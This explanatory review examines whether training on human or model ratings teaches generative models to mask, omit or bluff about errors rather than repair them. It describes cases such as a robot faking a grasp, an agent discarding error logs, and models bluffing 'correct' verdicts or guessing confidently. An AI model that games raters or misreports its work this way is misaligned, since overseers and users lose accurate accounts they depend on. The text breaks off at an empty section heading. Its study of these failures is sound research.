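# Do generative models learn to hide their errors from raters instead of fixing them?

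## What counts as hiding an error rather than fixing it

A generative model produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. Developers usually train it first to imitate a large body of existing material. Raters, who can be people or other models, then score its outputs, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. Raters can't penalize errors they don't notice, so an output with an unnoticed error gets the same score as a correct one. Scores can therefore rise because the model makes fewer errors or because its errors have become harder to see.

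Researchers saw the second possibility several years before ChatGPT. In June 2017 the AI company OpenAI, working with the safety team of the laboratory DeepMind, announced a way of training simulated robots and game-playing programs from human judgments. People watched pairs of short videos and picked the better attempt. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand between them and the camera, so it "only appeared to be grasping" them. The raters were fooled because they saw the scene from only one angle. The team then drew thick white lines into the scene to help people judge depth, and left the training method unchanged.

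### How raters shape a model

The paper behind the announcement, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, sets out the method. A person sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

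$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The robot's controller then practises against the reward model, shifting towards movements that score well. This saves a great deal of labour, since people need to judge less than 1% of what the robot does.

Errors that raters miss also carry over into the reward model. The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, printed in an appendix, include "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The researchers also dropped the usual penalty for straining the robot's joints, because raters can't see torque in a video. They allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that any answer was random. But a bad camera angle pushes every rater toward the same mistake on the same clip, so collecting more comparisons only teaches the reward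 model that mistake more exactly.

This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it is applied to language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a text-completing model to answer questions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate many answers and adjust it towards those that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The reward model approximates the raters' verdicts, which are themselves approximations of the correct ones.

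Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often replace people with a language model, called a judge. In the common form that Lambert reproduces, the judge receives a question, two answers and instructions to compare them, explain its view and name a winner without being swayed by the answers' order or length. The instructions do not include the correct answer. In other versions, the judge rates how well an answer meets a written principle or a checklist for the particular request.

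Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on tasks that a program can grade. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. A model asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers gets the reward if the function passes a set of tests. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimisation in such domains, meaning that they seldom gain reward without getting better at the task. That depends on how much the program checks. The tests in Lambert's illustration try only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that merely stored those three answers would pass without being able to compute any other Fibonacci number.

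Ratings can also favour well-hidden errors over visible ones when no training takes place. A developer may generate a dozen answers and keep the one a judge likes best, or use ratings to decide which version of a model to release.

### Four things that can happen to an error

If raters penalise a model's error and their complaints stop after more training, the output could have changed in four ways. In repair, the model now gets right what it used to get wrong. In masking, the error is still there but raters are less likely to notice it. In avoidance, the output omits the part where the error would have appeared, with no note of the omission. In disclosure, the output includes a note of what is missing, uncertain or failed. Masking and avoidance both count as concealment. The invented cases below follow one error in each medium.

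| | Text: a chemist's biography gives the wrong year for her doctorate | Code: a function that averages temperatures crashes on blank cells | Image: a pianist at the keyboard has six fingers on one hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The year is right | The function skips the blanks and the average is right | The hand has five fingers |
| Masking | The same wrong year, now "according to university records" | The function counts blanks as zero and prints a believable, wrong average | The sixth finger is still there, in deep shadow |
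| Avoidance | The doctorate has vanished from the biography | The function reads only the files without blanks and presents the result as the average of all | The pianist's back hides the keyboard and both hands |
| Disclosure | The text says that the year is uncertain | The function stops and lists the cells it could not read | A note beside the picture warns that one hand is malformed |

The masked code is a silent failure because it runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. The fake grasp of 2017 was also masking, since the robot still failed at the task and the raters stopped noticing.

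Avoidance is the hardest of the four to identify, because every output leaves something out. A two-sentence biography may reasonably omit the subject's doctorate. An omission counts as avoidance only if the request called for the missing part, so one has to know what a complete output would have contained. Pictures and videos also have no obvious place to admit an error, so a model that returns only an image can repair, mask or avoid the error but can hardly disclose it.

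### Why intent does not enter into it

A model can hide errors without intending to, although words like "hide" and "conceal" suggest a purpose. If fake grasps earn as much reward as real ones and are easier to perform, training will make them common, whether or not the controller represents a camera or a human rater.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses two coins to decide what to write. One coin decides whether it writes that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will trade and will not admit it. Anyone judging by outputs alone would call the system deceitful in those cases, although nothing in it chooses the falsehood for its effect. Shkolnikov then separates claims that researchers tend to run together. A misleading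 output does not establish that the model favoured it over the truth, since language models choose their words partly at random. Even if the model does prefer the false answer, that preference may not have developed because misleading someone was advantageous. If it did, the strategy may still have come from the training data or the prompt.

Training with raters differs from the coins in that it selects outputs for their effect on an observer. But the training procedure does the selecting, and the finished model need not plan to have that effect. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, uses a similar test that leaves out intentions and considers only whether a system's signals produce false beliefs that lead to outcomes favouring the system. Concealment as defined above requires even less, only that the error or the gap remains and the rater is less likely to catch it. The model's internal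 workings matter more for remedies, since a model can admit an error only if something in it registers the error.

### When a hedge is an admission

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "I think", that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. Hedges are sometimes evasive, but they count as disclosure when they are well calibrated, meaning that the hedged claims turn out wrong about as often as the wording implies. Unlike masking, well-calibrated hedges help raters find likely errors.

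For example, a model might write a text with 100 claims, 80 of them true. If it hedges 25 claims, including 15 of the 20 false ones, a reader knows that the plain claims are about 93% reliable and the hedged ones 40%, and can check accordingly. If it instead writes "probably" in front of all 100, and "probably" means 80%, the wording is calibrated on average, but the reader can't use it to find the errors. So the hedges also have to separate stronger claims from weaker ones.

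*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews work finding that current models' hedges are often miscalibrated and do not reliably match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models word probabilities, cites findings that models tend to answer decisively rather than express uncertainty. In one experiment it describes, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.

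### Why approval cannot settle the question

For outputs that are simply right or wrong, and raters who simply accept or reject, the relation between approval and accuracy is exact:

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Here $p$ is the approval rate, $a$ is accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers that the rater accepts, and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. The formula just adds the approvals of right answers to the approvals of wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for LLM judges. They correct for the judges' errors with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

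Suppose a model initially gets 60% of its answers right, and the rater accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. If approval rises to 78% after more training, the model may be getting more answers right, or the rater may be accepting more of its wrong ones.

| Out of 100 answers | At first | Accuracy rises to 80% | False-positive rate doubles to 60% |
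|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 54 | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong and accepted | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Approved in total | 66 | 78 | 78 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 18% | 8% | 31% |

In the first history, the model has fixed half of its errors. In the second, it has fixed none, and the rater approves twice as many of them as before. The approval rate is the same in both, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The difference matters to anyone who relies on approved answers, because 8% of those are wrong in the first history and 31% in the second. Approval can also rise for a third, innocent reason, which is that the model may explain its right answers better, so the rater rejects fewer of them. In this example, that could raise approval to 72% at most.

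Knowing the rater's error rates helps only if the rates are current. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend solves the formula for accuracy, giving $a = (p-f)/(t-f)$. With the original error rates, an approval of 78% gives an accuracy of 80%. That is right for the first history but 20 points too high for the second, because masking is a change in $f$.

A shift in the other direction can hide a real improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which a new system is 2 percentage points better than the old one, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise its right answers, so the measured score falls by a quarter of a point. Outputs from before and after the change therefore both need ground truth, meaning the correct verdict from a check that the rater did not have.

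Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, can miss avoidance. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, seven of them true, and the next version drops the three false ones without saying so. Precision rises from 70% to 100%, as if the errors had been fixed. The omission shows up only if we also measure coverage, which is how much of the required content is still there.

### What theory, experiment and observation can each show

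Mathematical arguments can show when hiding an error is rewarded more than fixing it, given assumptions about what the rater sees and believes. How often those assumptions hold in real training is an empirical question.

Experiments can identify causes. A researcher trains a model against a rater, compares its outputs from before and after training with the ground truth, and computes each term of the formula separately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that human approval rose after RLHF while correctness hardly changed, and that people accepted more of the wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a judge in place of people and found that approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Such control requires a set-up that may be unlike commercial training, for example with small models or raters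 under time pressure.

Observing deployed systems can show that silent failures and unfounded reports of success occur in real use, and how often they occur in a given sample. Outsiders can seldom tell whether training on raters' judgments caused them, because they rarely have a version of the same model without that training to compare.

Striking single cases deserve particular caution. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive utterances but seldom asked how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Similarly, a transcript in which a coding agent covers up a failed test can't show that agents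 tend to hide errors until someone has counted how often they fail tests and report the failures plainly.

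## Theory: when training favours hiding an error

Training on ratings favours hiding an error when the hidden error earns more reward than a repaired or admitted one. Several groups have worked out mathematically when this happens, each using simplified assumptions about the rater and the model in training. These assumptions differ on where the mistake comes from, and a remedy for one kind of mistake may not help with another.

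### Raters who see only part of what happened

The robot that faked its grasp in 2017 fooled its raters because they had only one camera angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about raters who see only part of what happens. An agent passes through a sequence of states $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The rater sees only an observation of the sequence, such as a log file, and different sequences can produce the same log. So the rater scores the log by the average value of the sequences that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one seems. This score is $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$.

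Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. The reward it learns is therefore $G_{\text{obs}}$. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, then training pushes up $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over what the agent does. The developer wanted a high $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$. Raters can err in both directions, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

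$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average under a policy. Two kinds of bad behaviour follow, each relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The agent looks better, and the rater overrates it more.
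- Overjustification: $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The rater underrates the agent less, but the agent does worse work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

The theorem concerns a policy $\pi^*$ that is truly the best but does not look the best, and a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that looks the best but isn't. If a given state always produces the same observation, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is short. For any policy, the gap between appearance and truth is

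$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

For answers that are either right or wrong, these errors are terms in the approval formula. With accuracy $a$ and false-positive rate $f$, the average overestimation is $(1-a)f$, the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted. It can rise because the rater accepts a larger share of the wrong answers, which is masking, or because more answers are wrong.

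#### The agent that hides its error log

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, and a rater reads the log. If the agent installs CUDA normally, a failure leaves an error message. The agent can also add a command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$, because the person would rather know.

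If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half of the time, $r=1$ and $p_H=0.5$. The rater then values this log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure.

| What the agent does | True value if CUDA fails | Value to the rater if CUDA fails | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
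|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards error messages | −5 | −2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | no attempt | no attempt | 1 | −2 |

The installation fails equally often in the first two rows. Discarding the messages lowers the true score by half a point but raises the rater's score by a full point, so RLHF selects it. This happens whenever $p_H$ is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 5/6 here. The rater would have to be more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure before honest logging scored higher. Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents at many settings, and the agents switched from hiding to logging exactly at the threshold this formula gives.

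Making raters more suspicious only partly solves the problem, because it can lead to overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and that the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. The trained agent therefore attempts the CUDA installation with full logging, which is worth −2.5 on average but looks better to the rater than silence.

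Training can also go wrong when the rater is trusting. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library that shows no message under the default settings when it installs successfully. If the rater is 90% confident that no message means success, the trained agent skips installing NumPy. This report counts that as avoidance, because the person wanted NumPy and the log doesn't show that it is missing.

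A developer who knew exactly what raters infer from each log could build those inferences into the learning procedure. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, and the agent found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the error-log example with the numbers in the table, it kept hiding errors. Several reward functions fit those ratings equally well, including some that reward hiding errors, so even unlimited ratings could not have identified the right one.

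The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a single rater with fixed values who is more likely to choose an option the better it looks. These assumptions favour the training method, so the result can't be blamed on careless or inconsistent raters. A more questionable assumption is that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. If the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear. The theorem also compares the trained agent with the best possible agent, not with itself before training, so an agent could improve a great deal in training and still count as deceptively inflating its results.

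### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

An agent that hides its log benefits from what the rater can't see, but guessing can raise a model's score even when the grader has the correct answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. They prove that, whatever a model believes about the correct answer, abstaining is never its best response under such grading.

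Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the rest. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, and an average of 68 if it guesses. A leaderboard would therefore rank it higher for guessing, even though guessing produces an average of 32 false answers.

Some ignorance of this kind is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to imitate that text can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than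 a fair answer containing false claims.

Their proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the instructions. If the test asks for answers only above a confidence of $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a chance $q$ of being right then expects

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $q>t$. With $t=0.5$ the deduction is 1 point, and the guesser above falls from 68 to 36 while the candid model keeps its 60. With $t=0.9$ the deduction is 9 points.

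This argument explains why disclosure is rare, but it does not by itself explain masking, because the grader still marks a wrong guess as wrong. The harm falls on later users, who get guesses and knowledge in the same confident wording. A fallible grader, however, can also reward errors it fails to detect. On four of the ten benchmarks, a language model does some or all of the grading and may accept a wrong guess, which increases the incentive to guess.

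The argument linking tests to training is also less rigorous than the mathematics. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations cause false statements only indirectly, to the extent that developers train and select models to score well on them.

### When bluffing beats trying

Penalising wrong answers works only if the grader can recognise them, and often it can recognise only some. If a model says that a Python function is buggy and gives an input on which it fails, a program can confirm this by running the function. But no set of tests can confirm a model's claim that the function is correct, because it may still fail on an untested input. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ask when a reward based on such one-sided checking teaches a model to bluff.

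Their reward is $b$ whenever the model answers "correct", without any check. It is $r$ for "buggy" with a working counterexample, and zero for "buggy" with a failed one. A model that bluffs by answering "correct" on a buggy program therefore always receives $b$. If it makes an honest attempt instead, it finds a counterexample with probability $p$ and receives $pr$ on average.

The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If $k$ of $n$ answers are bluffs, the average reward is $[kb+(n-k)pr]/n$, and a bluff exceeds it by

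$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr)$$

Training reduces bluffing if $pr/b>1$ and increases it if $pr/b<1$. With $b=0.6$, $r=1$ and $p=0.5$, a group of eight answers with four bluffs has an average reward of 0.55. The bluffs score 0.05 above this and the attempts average 0.05 below it, so the next version of the model bluffs slightly more.

#### The pull of the correct programs

The simple rule leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and reinforcing it there also makes the model likelier to say it about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov work out how much this matters. Let $h$ be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. A group of answers on that program pushes the verdict in proportion to $h(1-h)$, which is zero once the model always gives the same verdict, times the difference in average pay between the two verdicts. Adding up the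 pushes from all programs, the model becomes more honest on buggy programs when

$$W_t(\tilde p\,r-b)-s\,W_o\,c>0$$

Here $W_t$ and $W_o$ are the sums of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy and the correct programs. The success rate $\tilde p$ is an average that gives most weight to the programs on which the model still wavers. On correct programs the right verdict pays $c$ more than the wrong one. The coupling $s$ measures how far training on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with training on another buggy program. Dividing through by $W_t\,b$ turns this into

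$$\tilde p\,r/b>1+\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the pull of the correct programs, $s\,W_o\,c$, as a multiple of $W_t\,b$.

As training continues, the model becomes consistent on correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks, and $\kappa$ becomes negligible, which leaves the simple rule. The derivation holds for small training steps and uses an average in place of each program's individual influence on every other program.

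#### Where honesty broke down

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on small open models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Most runs used Datalog, a simple logic language in which the model must say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A program can check both verdicts in Datalog, but the researchers still gave a reward of $b$ for unproved claims that the goal follows, to imitate the uncheckable verdict on code. For Python, they had tests that would have exposed the bluffs but didn't use them, so that each buggy program stood in for one whose bug the tests miss.

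A run counted as collapsed if the model ended up honest on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff, and as surviving if it was honest on at least 60%. The table gives the values of $pr/b$ closest to the break, with $p$ measured before training. "Sharpened" models had first gone through training that gave reward only for valid proofs and refutations.

| Task and starting model | $p$ | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
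|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. That is good support for a rule with no fitted constants, though the brackets on code are wide and most of their endpoints are based on one run each.

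Some runs survived at ratios slightly below 1 because practice under a checker makes a model better at honest attempts. This raises $p$ during training and can carry the ratio past 1 before bluffs replace the honest attempts. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but improving did not increase it. At a ratio of 0.95 on two-level Datalog, all four runs with the checker lost most of their honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and every lottery run collapsed.

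Average reward alone doesn't determine whether training favours hiding errors. A grader that accepts honest work at the right overall rate, but regardless of whether the work is valid, gives a model no incentive to improve, and bluffing still earns more reward.

#### The early dip and the ceiling

The effect of $\kappa$ is visible early in training. On code, $1+\kappa$ starts at about 2.1, so a ratio of 1.25 is above the final threshold but below the starting one. The Qwen coder, trained at that ratio, called 66% of buggy programs buggy at the start, 0% after 30 steps and 39% by step 100. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 30 would have concluded that the reward taught bluffing. Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip, and the figure was 92% after ten steps, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

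Raising the reward for honest verdicts has the same side effect. The measured couplings predict that above a ratio of about $pr/b=2.2$, the reward for finding bugs starts to make verdicts on correct programs less accurate. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. The coder wrongly flagged over half of the correct programs, but a developer who tracked only its score on buggy programs, which had reached 93%, would have missed this.

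A gentler remedy is to start with a generous reward and reduce it later. On three-level Datalog at $pr/b=0.92$, models trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%. The sharpened model, switched to the same reward, never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. Its success rate had already risen enough to bring its own ratio to 1.07.

#### When "I don't know" is the bluff

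On grade-school mathematics, the model got 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, the kind of deduction Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. The guaranteed score now goes to the admission of ignorance, which nobody can check. Adding $\lambda$ to every score gives the earlier scheme, with $b=\lambda$ and $r=1+\lambda$, so the threshold is $\lambda=p/(1-p)$, or 2.34 for this model.

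With a quarter of that deduction, the trained model declined only 1–3% of problems. With four times as much, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training. The larger deduction is about 9.4 points, close to the 9 that corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold. The model was told to say when it was unsure but was not told the threshold, although Kalai and colleagues consider stating it essential. Still, the result is a warning for any reward that gives credit for admitting failure, because an admission that nobody can check can be as uninformative as a bluff.

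#### What a collapsed model still registers

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined ten Datalog models whose honesty had collapsed. Before the training, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an item is true. After the training, the same probe still scored the derivable item higher in 92–99% of random pairs of one derivable and one underivable item. But its scores for underivable items had risen, so at the original cut-off it labelled 55–98% of them derivable, much as the models now did in their answers. At least in this small setting, then, the models still contained the information needed for an honest answer, though it no longer reached their output, and a better reward could draw on it.

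### When a grading rule induces real effort

The threshold for bluffing compares one honest action with one dishonest action. Economists and computer scientists have studied a broader version of the problem, in which a person facing an evaluation divides effort among several activities. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) determine exactly when an evaluator can steer that effort.

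In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the two scores. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to the test score and 2 to the homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. Cheating or copying raises a single score faster than studying does, but matching the effect of one hour of studying on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. The teacher can therefore get the student to spend all their time studying by balancing the weights on the two scores. If scores rise in proportion to effort and count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 units to the total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. If only the test counted, the student would cheat.

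If studying added only 1 unit to each score, a third of an hour of each trick would replace an hour of studying, and no weighting of the scores could induce it. In general, an evaluator can't induce an activity if the agent can replace it with less total effort spent elsewhere and do at least as well on everything the evaluator sees. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the only obstacle. They also prove that if some rule that rewards higher scores induces the desired effort, a weighted sum does too.

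Applied to generative models, this suggests that several imperfect checks can succeed together even if each would fail alone. A correct biography reads well, agrees with its sources and passes a spot check of its dates. Confident wording only improves how well it reads. Training favours hiding errors instead if one easy trick satisfies all the checks, which might happen if they are all language models that give higher scores to the same style.

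The analogy has limits. In the theorem, the agent has a budget of hours, knows the rule and responds to it optimally, and the evaluator knows how much each activity contributes to each score. A language model in training has no such budget, and its developers seldom know how much persuasive wording adds to a rating. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by allowing pass-or-fail rules, more general cost functions and agents who only partly understand how they are being judged.

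### What happens when a reward model is pushed too far

All the results so far take the reward as given. In RLHF it comes from a reward model, which makes its own mistakes in predicting what raters would say. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training exploits those mistakes. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

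The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. When the researchers generated $n$ answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all of the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ fitted better. The first formula passed a fair test: the researchers chose it from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results with 60,000.

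Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimization also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

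How far it is safe to push depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, apart from constants, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model. Allowing more divergence than the logarithm of the data supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They checked the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and it accounted for 97–99% of the variation. The logarithm makes progress by data alone very slow. Leaving constants aside, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion.

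These curves measure reward hacking in general. The gold score can fall without the model hiding anything, for example because its outputs have become repetitive or long-winded. More importantly, the gold model is right by definition, so the experiments capture the reward model's mistakes about the raters but not the raters' mistakes about the outputs. More data reduces the reward model's mistakes, but Lang and colleagues assume unlimited data and their agent still hides its error log.

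### What the models leave out

In the theorem about partial views, the observation depends only on what happened, and the agent cannot talk to the rater. Most of a language model's output is talk, which can describe the model's work, cite a source or sound confident. Each of these may change what a rater believes without changing anything the rater could inspect. Raters may also have all the information they need but lack the time or knowledge to use it. The mathematics of beliefs could in principle cover these cases, but it doesn't predict how much a confident tone would raise a rating.

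The guessing argument is also harder to apply to long answers, because it treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with ten. It also leaves out the many ways of signalling uncertainty short of "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues say include omitting doubtful details. Treating omission as a signal of uncertainty seems fair for a short factual question. But in a long report, where the reader expects certain contents, omitting them silently is avoidance, and a formula with only right, wrong and abstain cannot represent it.

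Most of the results identify the best response to a reward but don't show whether training finds it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces occasionally. A model that never discards its error messages is never rewarded for doing so, whatever the rater suspects. Bottman and Oblomkov follow training step by step, and the dips and recoveries they find show that the outcome can be hard to predict from the first steps. But their models choose between two verdicts, and the instructions give them the bluff, so they don't have to discover it.

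Raters also change. People who discover one hidden failure read the next error-free log more suspiciously, and developers rewrite a judge's instructions after an embarrassing mistake. In the error-log example, this would raise $p_H$ and might lead the agent to return to honest logging or to make wasteful displays of effort. The value of $p_H$ for real raters has to be measured.

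## Experiments with human raters

Experiments with people can measure how much a confident tone raises ratings and whether a model learns to use that tone during training. Most test only the raters, by showing them outputs that differ in tone or truth. Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of training, by comparing people's judgments of a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Critics have disputed their result, mainly because of the information available to the model and its reward model during training.

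### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with instructions that the raters could not see. One instruction asked for authoritative, persuasive answers, and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts on their own to estimate the true error rate.

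The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, most of all in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious texts. Raters like these would penalise a model for sounding unsure even when it had become more accurate. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the texts, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

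Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, which came from a different group of raters. That doesn't show that the tone caused the high scores, since good answers may sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in size, data and training method, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness.

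### Convincing falsehoods

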